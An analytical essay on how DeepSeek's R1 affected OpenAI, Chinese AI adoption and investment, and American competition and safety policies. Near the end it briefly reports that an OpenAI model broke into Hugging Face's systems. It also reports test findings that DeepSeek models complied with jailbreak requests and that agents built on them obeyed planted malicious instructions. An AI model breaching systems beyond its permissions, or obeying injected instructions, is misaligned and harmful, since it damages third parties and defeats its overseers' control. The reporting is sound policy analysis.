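Altman publicly tied OpenAI's release schedule to DeepSeek. He wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He didn't name the releases, but his promise is good evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's planning. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out on schedule at the end of January and cannot count as a release that R1 brought forward. NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon* reported that Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, that o3-mini was finished and would launch in a couple of weeks.

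OpenAI included o3-mini in the free version of ChatGPT, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, so people could use a reasoning model without paying, as they already could with DeepSeek. However, when Altman explained the launch plans on 17 January, he cited feedback from users. Prices were also falling before R1. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every test at about a tenth of the price. A price cut in 2025 would have to be steeper than that before much of it could be attributed to DeepSeek.

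R1 showed users its full chain of reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. After R1, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said that the company would show more of its models' thinking "very very soon", and All Global News attributed the rethink to DeepSeek. Thurrott wrote that o3-mini copied DeepSeek by showing its thinking, but *Reasoning in High Gear* lists it among the models that hide their reasoning. Showing more reasoning meant giving up some protection against imitators, so the change is better evidence of competitive pressure than a launch OpenAI had already planned. The change made the product more appealing without making the model more capable.

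DeepSeek was not the only possible influence here. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, from 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking both displayed their reasoning before R1 did, although Amodei believed R1 was the first model to do so. Unlike the other two, R1 reached millions of people.

When asked on Reddit about releasing model weights, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI was on the wrong side of history*. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to the "DeepSeek shock" in its headline, but Altman's answer did not mention DeepSeek. In August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight models, gpt-oss. Meta and the French company Mistral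 had offered such models for years without OpenAI following, so DeepSeek's success probably helped change its mind. The release would mainly affect adoption.

In his reply to R1, Altman defended OpenAI's plans to build more computing capacity, writing that compute was "more important now than ever before". Amodei likewise expected companies to put any savings into smarter models. American companies' spending plans for 2026 show that the fears of 27 January were wrong. However, both executives mentioned DeepSeek to explain why they would not spend less, and neither said it was a reason to spend more than before.

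### A shock or a point on the curve

Amodei's essay is the best argument that R1 changed little about the technology. He argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling by about a factor of four each year. V3 was about a year newer than the American models it resembled, so it should have cost a quarter as much. He also judged it somewhat worse than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again, to an eighth of theirs. If an American model cost $45 million, for example, V3 should have cost about $5.6 million, which is almost exactly the figure DeepSeek reported.

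The calculation depends heavily on the fourfold annual rate, which Amodei offered as a guess. His team's published estimate, from 2020, was a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, starting from the same $45 million model, V3 would be expected to cost about $13 million, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. Amodei had reason to use a higher rate, since the older estimate ignored improvements in hardware and progress had probably sped up since. But V3 matched Meta's Llama 3.1, which was less than a year old, with an eleventh of the chip-hours, a bigger saving than even Amodei's rate would produce. DeepSeek's costs may have been on trend compared with Anthropic's but far below it compared with Meta's, which would help explain why Axios named Meta among the companies that R1 alarmed.

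Amodei also had a stake as the head of a competitor, and he wrote the essay to argue that DeepSeek's success was no reason to loosen export controls.

Amodei was more dismissive of R1 than of V3. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a little spending brought large gains, and that any company with a strong base model could make a model like R1. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for this stage supports him. A reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, fairly asked whether the big laboratories had already known that the R1-Zero method would work, or whether Amodei was playing it down.

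The published method mattered to researchers outside those laboratories. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that other groups' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it worked. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its algorithms. These accounts are the best evidence that R1 sped up research, though it did so because DeepSeek shared its method rather than through rivalry. R1 probably helped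 outside researchers more than it helped OpenAI, which already had a reasoning model.

Amodei predicted that American companies would soon achieve the same savings, and later tests support his prediction. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best.

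CAISI also found DeepSeek's models less secure than the American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Some of CAISI's tests were private, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and presented the results as proof of American dominance. But Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also warned that users could get round R1's safeguards to obtain plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning would make such plans more workable.

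The American lead in capability had widened again, but the use of Chinese models was still spreading. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

### The comparison with Sputnik

Commentators likened R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, rejected the comparison in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. The Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American expertise or resources, and the two powers developed their technology in near-total secrecy. CSIS argued that China and the United States, by contrast, use each other's AI research, open-source tools and hardware.

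With R1, technology moved in both directions between the United States and China. DeepSeek built the model using American chips, Google's transformer architecture, and a training algorithm that simplified a method OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. DeepSeek then used R1's outputs to train six smaller models and gave those away as well. Two of them were versions of Meta's open-weight Llama, so American users could download Llama with DeepSeek's improvements.

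Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, whereas R1 reproduced an ability that OpenAI had started selling months earlier. American engineers already knew such a model was possible, but they learned from R1 how to build one and roughly what it would cost.

CSIS still thought that a later Chinese breakthrough could become a Sputnik moment unless the United States invested more in AI infrastructure, encouraged open-source development and revised its export controls. It also suspected the Chinese government of orchestrating the launch of R1 alongside three other Chinese models, but offered no evidence beyond the timing. The Sputnik comparison best describes the American reaction. As with Sputnik, the public suddenly learned that a rival was closer than it had assumed, and politicians began to treat a technical achievement as a test of national standing.

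## How DeepSeek's success affected investment and adoption in China

R1 alarmed American investors, but in China, companies, hospitals and government offices rushed to use it. One success can spread through an economy in several steps, though China only partly followed this pattern. When a capable model is free to download, organisations can try it cheaply. Rival developers then cut their prices or give away their own models to keep customers. If senior officials approve of the model, local governments and state companies feel safe installing it. Growing use also attracts investors, whose money pays for chips and the next model. In China, prices had collapsed eight months before R1, and venture funding was still falling in the months after it.

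### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek released its V2 model in early May 2024 and charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens. On 15 May ByteDance priced its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan. Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan on 21 May, and four hours later the search company Baidu made two of its lighter Ernie models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

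ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* credits DeepSeek alone with starting China's AI price war, while Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, begins with ByteDance. DeepSeek moved first, but ByteDance was the bigger threat to the other large companies. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot already had more monthly iPhone users than Baidu's, and Caixin Global (2024) reported that Tencent cut its prices in response to ByteDance.

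These companies had little AI income to lose, so giving away a light model was a cheap way to attract cloud customers. In one quarter shortly before the price war, AI models and related services brought in only 6.9% of Baidu's cloud revenue of 4.7 billion yuan, or about 320 million yuan.

Low prices alone did not make AI a mass product. The number of generative AI users in China grew only 8% in the half-year after the cuts, from 230 million in June 2024 to 249 million that December, according to the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a government-controlled body. However, the cuts mainly benefited businesses that build services on the models, and those businesses used the models more. ByteDance said in December 2024 that its Doubao models were processing more than 4 trillion tokens a day, up from roughly 0.1 trillion in May.

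### The rush to install DeepSeek

Before R1, cheap access to AI models was of little use to Chinese state institutions, because the best models were either foreign-controlled or closed. Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) explains that this made the models risky or expensive for them to use. With R1, a government office could run a leading model on its own machines, keep its documents there and pay DeepSeek nothing.

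Shenzhen's Longgang district installed R1 for more than 20,000 civil servants in early February 2025, and on 18 February the neighbouring district of Futian introduced 70 "AI employees", according to China Daily. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek, according to a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). Beijing's city government used it to answer questions from people registering companies. Guiyang, in the south-west, added it to a public hotline and to an emergency dispatch system that can recommend first aid.

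State energy companies adopted DeepSeek just as quickly. *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (Li, 2025) lists Sinopec, PetroChina and four others that had built DeepSeek into their own language models by late February. These companies already had language models, so R1 improved existing projects.

More than 20 car brands, the five largest phone sellers in China and nearly 100 hospitals announced that they would use DeepSeek, according to a Rest of World article quoted by Human Progress. The appliance maker Midea put it in air conditioners. Tencent, which develops its own Hunyuan models, added DeepSeek's R1 model to its Yuanbao chatbot in February and began testing it in the search function of WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. It could use a competitor's model because DeepSeek let anyone use R1 commercially. Tencent also kept developing its own models, and in March it launched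 an upgraded reasoning model, Hunyuan-T1.

Some of these announcements probably overstated what R1 could do. Three weeks after R1's release, Ningbo Zhoushan Port said it was using DeepSeek to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 works only with text, so other software must have read the images.

Officials also had political reasons to adopt AI quickly. China's leaders invited AI entrepreneurs to high-level Communist Party meetings and encouraged local governments to deploy AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that provincial authorities wanted to attract investment and show they were competent administrators. Local governments and state companies had rushed to buy AI products for similar reasons after the national AI plan of 2017.

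### Users and tokens

Official counts show very fast growth in use:

| Date | Generative AI users | Share of population | Tokens processed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 0.1 trillion |
| End of 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% | just over 1 trillion |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | over 30 trillion |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | – | – | 140 trillion |
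| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% | over 500 trillion |

The number of generative AI users in China grew most in the six months when DeepSeek became famous, which is the best evidence that DeepSeek affected adoption. China gained 266 million users in the first half of 2025, after gaining about 19 million in the previous six months. It then gained 87 million in the second half of 2025 and around 100 million in the first half of 2026. These figures come from CNNIC, as reported in Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*, Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) and Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

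Other companies attracted some of those users. Tencent and others were putting chatbots into apps that people already used, and ByteDance was promoting Doubao. These efforts were partly a response to DeepSeek, but some of them would have happened anyway.

The figures for token use are less reliable. TechNode (2025), Fujian Provincial Government (2026) and TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) together report a thirtyfold rise in the first half of 2025. But the official figure for the start of that year, just over 1 trillion a day, is less than the 4 trillion ByteDance had already reported for Doubao alone. Starting from 4 trillion, the increase would be about eightfold at most. NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push* reports that in November 2026 the head of the National Data Administration promised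 better standards for measuring tokens.

CGTN (2026) reported that Doubao, a model built by a competitor of DeepSeek, was processing more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. That would be 86% of the national total for that month, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Even if the true share was much lower, Doubao handled a large part of China's AI use. The national count may also leave out some of the work that hospitals and government offices do with DeepSeek on their own machines.

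### Investment plans and new capital

Investors in large Chinese technology companies reacted immediately. *China tech firms like Alibaba and Lenovo are rallying on DeepSeek hype* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had risen 70% by 21 February 2025, mainly because of excitement about AI. Three days later Alibaba announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years.

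The timing makes it plausible that DeepSeek had some influence on Chinese spending, but that spending was already rising. Tencent's capital spending reached 76.8 billion yuan in 2024, more than three times its 2023 total, and DeepSeek had been famous for only a few weeks by the end of that year.

Even after these increases, Chinese companies spend far less than American ones:

| Company | Period | Capital spending or AI investment |
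|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2024 | about $11 billion |
| Alibaba | Three years from 2025 | at least $53 billion planned |
| ByteDance | 2026 | up to $70 billion under consideration |
| Microsoft | 2025 | about $80 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 | up to $725 billion planned |

Alibaba's plan averages less than $18 billion a year, but at its actual rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would spend about $30 billion a year. With the most that ByteDance was considering spending, the two companies' total would be roughly $100 billion, about a seventh of the American total.

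Private investors in start-ups were slower to respond. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly 50% in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which the Carnegie Endowment attributed to slow economic growth, regulation and geopolitical uncertainty. New US Treasury rules had also made it harder to raise money from American investors. State companies and local governments led the first wave of DeepSeek projects instead, although many of them were heavily in debt.

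Investment rose later, in the first half of 2026, when Chinese AI companies raised about 250 billion yuan, or 182% of the total for all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026). There were only 78% as many deals as in all of 2025, so the average deal was more than twice as large.

The AI model developer Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of chatbots and video models, followed a day later. A listing lets early investors sell their shares, which makes it easier for the next developer to find backers. DeepSeek probably helped persuade investors that a Chinese developer could compete with American ones. But the listings came a year after DeepSeek released R1, and both companies had existed for years before that release.

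### AI Plus and the five-year plan

"AI Plus" is the Chinese government's main policy for making AI part of ordinary economic life. The name first appeared in 2024 and was modeled on an earlier campaign, Internet Plus. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment still considered it a rallying cry, since it had no detailed plan and assigned no specific duties to ministries. Provinces were already setting their own goals. Liaoning, in the north-east, wanted an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

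In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published national targets for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

The State Council did not explain what these percentages measure, so progress is hard to judge. If the share of people using generative AI is a fair guide, China is close to schedule. That share rose by 6.3 percentage points in the second half of 2025 and by at least 7 in the following six months. At that rate, it would pass 70% around the end of 2027. Factories have further to go, with just over 30% of China's larger manufacturers using AI, according to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026).

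The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the policy and gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A new $138 billion state venture fund will invest in them. The industry ministry's own five-year plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. China had 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier.

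Reaching the target would take growth of about 40% a year, much less than China has just achieved. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur expect 10,524 EFLOPS by 2030. The target therefore seems to follow the industry's expected growth and may add little to it.

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers treat AI mainly as a general-purpose technology that can improve manufacturing, health care, education and public services, rather than as a way to build AGI. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but Chan argued that the industry as a whole is competing in other areas, such as efficiency, adoption and robotics.

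Chan attributed this partly to government priorities and partly to a lack of compute and capital. For example, Chinese developers depend more than American ones on quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it needs less memory and computation. China also has an advantage in producing robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies still lead in self-driving cars and in some of the AI models that control robots.

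If Chan is right, a Chinese success such as R1 is more likely to speed up adoption in China than to start an all-out attempt to overtake OpenAI. But wide adoption also helps developers build their next models, because it brings in revenue and experience.

### Shallow use, idle data centres and thin profits

Many people counted as AI users in China may use it only lightly. In CNNIC's 2026 survey, 76% of users asked AI questions, but only 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. Fortune (2026) described people using AI to book travel, order food and hail rides. These uses are convenient but do not necessarily make the economy more productive.

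Token counts have a similar weakness. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told Global Times that making a short drama with AI can use far more tokens than drafting an article. Liu also said that companies will keep paying after a trial only if AI saves them money or helps them do more. There are some signs of benefits. Liaoning's public hotline, for example, cut response times by 30% with an AI agent that routes requests to the right department.

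Many Chinese data centres stood idle just as DeepSeek became popular. More than 500 new projects were announced in 2023 and 2024, some by companies with no background in computing, including a maker of the food additive MSG. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) cites a March 2025 MIT Technology Review report that up to 80% of the newly built computing resources were unused.

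DeepSeek's popularity did not automatically fill these centres, because developers had planned many of them for training models. Training requires a large cluster of connected chips, while running a model for customers can use smaller units, preferably near those customers. Sixth Tone argued that owners could convert the centres, and said a new one in Zhengzhou was reportedly giving local companies free computing vouchers.

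Use of China's computing facilities has since improved. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an official utilisation rate of 71.4% across all of them, but this average combines old and new equipment. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reported shortages of advanced capacity while weaker chips remained underused because of incompatible software and poor coordination.

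The problem persisted in November 2026. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that customers are in places that lack electricity, not in the places where it is cheap. Zheng also warned that a chip assigned to a customer may not be doing useful work, so the official rate could overstate real use.

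Profits remain small compared with this investment. The Chinese market for business AI agents was worth 21.2 billion yuan in 2025, less than half what Alibaba alone spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Zhipu's losses in the first half of 2026 were twice its revenue.

### What DeepSeek added

China had been promoting AI for more than seven years before DeepSeek released R1. Its national plan of July 2017 called for major breakthroughs by 2025 and for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan steered existing government venture funds towards AI, and China's share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

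ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then gave China a stronger push than the plan had, by showing Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind in language models. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed rules that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data. Scholars objected, companies such as Baidu lobbied against the draft, and the final version in July was much less strict. Carnegie Endowment attributes this change to the weak economy as well as to American competition, but it is still one of the clearest cases of a foreign rival leading a government to remove obstacles to AI.

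By May 2024 China had more than 200 large language models. Its internet regulator registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and the cumulative total had reached 924 by June 2026. Registrations averaged about 415 a year after the end of 2024, faster than before DeepSeek's R1, but they were already rising steeply before its release.

Without DeepSeek, China would still have had many models, low prices, new data centres and an AI Plus campaign, but probably fewer generative AI users in mid-2025. If growth had continued at its late-2024 pace, CNNIC would have counted about 268 million users that June instead of 515 million. That difference overstates DeepSeek's effect, because Alibaba was also improving its open-weight Qwen models, and one of them might have set off a similar rush a few months later. DeepSeek's clearest effect was to make adoption happen sooner, especially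 in state institutions that had been waiting for a capable domestic model they could run themselves.

The evidence that R1 made Chinese models improve faster is weaker. According to TechNode, industry representatives said in August 2026 that the time between model updates had shrunk from about three months to between four and six weeks. Developers under pressure would release updates more often, but each update might contain fewer improvements. The representatives' comments also do not separate DeepSeek's influence from that of American competitors or better coding tools.

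DeepSeek's success also brought closer government supervision. By mid-2025, authorities in its home province of Zhejiang were reportedly screening potential investors and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, and some employees had handed in their passports. These measures could help DeepSeek keep its engineers but could also make it harder to raise money or work with researchers abroad.

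## Competition among American developers

DeepSeek's effect on American developers is easier to judge when compared with their effect on each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing closely before DeepSeek released R1, and they have since made several costly decisions in response to one another.

### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had released Gemini 3 in November, and it beat OpenAI's models on industry tests, PPC Land reported. Goldman (2025) also named Anthropic and Meta as rivals in an increasingly fierce race. Google had declared its own "code red" three years earlier, about two years before DeepSeek released R1, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned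 that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Google Search.

Altman postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, even though advertising would have brought in money that OpenAI needed. On 9 December the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that the company was pushing on the rate of improvement "in focus areas within the models" (Fortune, 2025), so the effort went beyond the design of the app. But the postponed work included agents, so OpenAI sped up one part of its development partly by slowing another.

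OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, ten days after Altman's memo. Training a frontier model takes far longer than that, so OpenAI must have started on it well before the memo. The memo may still have brought the launch forward or changed the final work on the model.

Altman reacted more strongly to Gemini 3 than to DeepSeek. After DeepSeek released R1, he promised to bring forward some releases, and OpenAI showed users more of its models' reasoning. After Gemini 3, he delayed a source of revenue. R1 only matched a model that OpenAI was already selling, whereas Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on the tests. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, from February 2025, Amodei counted DeepSeek as a possible addition to a group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta and xAI. Adding a competitor to a group of five increases the pressure somewhat, but probably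 less than giving a lone developer its first competitor.

The comparison is limited because reporters learned of the "code red" from an internal memo, while the evidence about OpenAI's response to DeepSeek comes mostly from Altman's public remarks. He may have given similar orders in January 2025 that nobody leaked.

### Leads of a few months

The top American developers continued to overtake each other in 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 both ranked above Moonshot's new Kimi K3. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in mid-October, IBTimes UK reported, and announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later, on the day of its quarterly results. According to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, Google wanted to counter the view that it had fallen behind. Pichai told analysts that the company was again "leading at the frontier". Google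 evidently chose the date of the Carbon announcement partly because of how investors saw it relative to its rivals.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said in November 2026 that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. He was arguing that American companies should slow down, which is easier to accept if the gap with China is wide. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave a similar outside estimate of six to seven months.

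These gaps can be put into the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader's caution depends on its lead over a rival divided by its hostility to that rival. If the nearest American rival is three months behind and the nearest Chinese rival is nine months behind, the Chinese company reduces the leader's caution more than the American one does only if the leader is more than three times as hostile to it.

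Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to pause, and he may well be that worried about it. A product manager who is losing subscribers to Gemini probably worries more about Google than about China. Competition with China may therefore matter more when a company considers stopping development altogether than when it decides whether to launch a model this month or next.

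Amodei also concedes that a company in the lead "accelerates the field". Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy is to pressure other companies into copying its safety practices, which he thinks works best from first place. The AI blogger thezvi objected that this also draws others into racing towards superintelligence, even though Anthropic could still set an example from second place. On both views, Anthropic contributes to the pace of American AI development.

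### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their forecasts for the whole year rose between January and July and then barely changed:

| Company | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast | Spent in third quarter |
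|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| **Total** | **over $640 billion** | **$720–745 billion** | **$720–740 billion** | **over $210 billion** |

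This spending uses up most of the companies' cash. The four together had $62 billion left over in the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion in the previous twelve. They expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars unless the industry slows down.

The companies mostly explain the spending to investors by citing customer demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet said that most of its spending was on technical infrastructure for AI. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse was expensive to run but would become more than ten times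 as cost-efficient within a year.

None of these explanations mentions China. That is only weak evidence that Chinese competition played no part, because executives have much more reason to tell shareholders about eager customers than about dangerous rivals. But The Business Times reported that investors feared both overspending and falling behind competitors by spending too little.

In October, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the top of the combined range of American companies' spending forecasts for 2026 fell by $5 billion. This suggests that the release did not frighten them into spending much more that year. However, Microsoft lowered its forecast because suppliers delivered capacity late, so a company that wanted to spend more might not have been able to. The planned increases for 2027 could still include some response to Kimi K3, but most of the growth in spending came before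 its release.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish rules for managing the most serious risks from their models, and both companies have written their competitors into them.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

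The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version to assess its new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

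In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to put adequate safeguards in place whatever other companies did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July explains that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet.

Some of Anthropic's promises remain unconditional, such as its promise to maintain or improve its current protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. But its commitments to delay "highly capable" models depend on its competitors. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it contributes to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

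| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
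| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if a competitor goes ahead without strong safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

American and Chinese competitors could release Anthropic from these commitments in different ways. If an American company were only a few months behind, Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead. A Chinese company with weak safeguards could release Anthropic from its promise to match everyone else's protection, because that promise applies only if all relevant competitors are careful. DeepSeek's poor results in CAISI's security tests make this a realistic possibility. Anthropic would have to judge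 whether a company six to twelve months behind will "soon" have a model that makes it a relevant competitor.

City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* attributed the February change in Anthropic's safety policy to competition from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Chinese developers of cheaper models. Anthropic itself blamed the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation. A spokesperson said the company had always said it would need to revise the policy quickly.

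The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic would no longer refuse to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else had already released one. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

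### Testing times

There is little public evidence that competition has shortened safety testing. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly cut its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies on automated tests, with in-depth reviews to make sure the tests measure the right things. Automated tests can be quicker, so a shorter review is not necessarily worse. Both American and Chinese competitors have caught up since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it is impossible to tell from the reports which of them caused any cut.

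In October 2024, Anthropic changed how often it fully assesses its models from every three months to every six, or sooner if their effective compute quadruples. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. This explanation is reasonable, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 can't have prompted the change, because it came three months later.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays for the sake of safety. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. These are significant sacrifices when competitors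 are only a few months apart, and they are evidence against the prediction that a smaller lead always reduces caution.

### China's share of the pressure

Without Chinese developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be a few months apart. Altman would still have had reason to declare a "code red", and the large technology companies would still have cloud customers waiting for capacity. If the leading American developer had only Chinese competitors, its lead would be six to twelve months. China therefore probably accounts for well under half of the competitive pressure on American frontier releases and spending. Its share may be larger for prices, open-weight releases and the political case against a pause.

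China's share of the competitive effect cannot be calculated exactly because pressure from Chinese rivals overlaps with pressure from American ones. Suppose, for illustration, that American rivals alone would make a leading developer work 10% faster and Chinese rivals alone 4% faster, though nobody has measured either figure. If only the nearest rival matters, the leader works 10% faster when it faces both. Removing the Chinese companies would then change nothing, but if the American rivals had already gone, removing the Chinese ones would eliminate the 4% speedup. The average of these two effects is 2 percentage points, which would make China's share a fifth of the total.

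The pressure that Chinese developers put on American ones also depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, about twice the current gap. When American companies push each other to release better models, they also give Chinese developers more to learn from.

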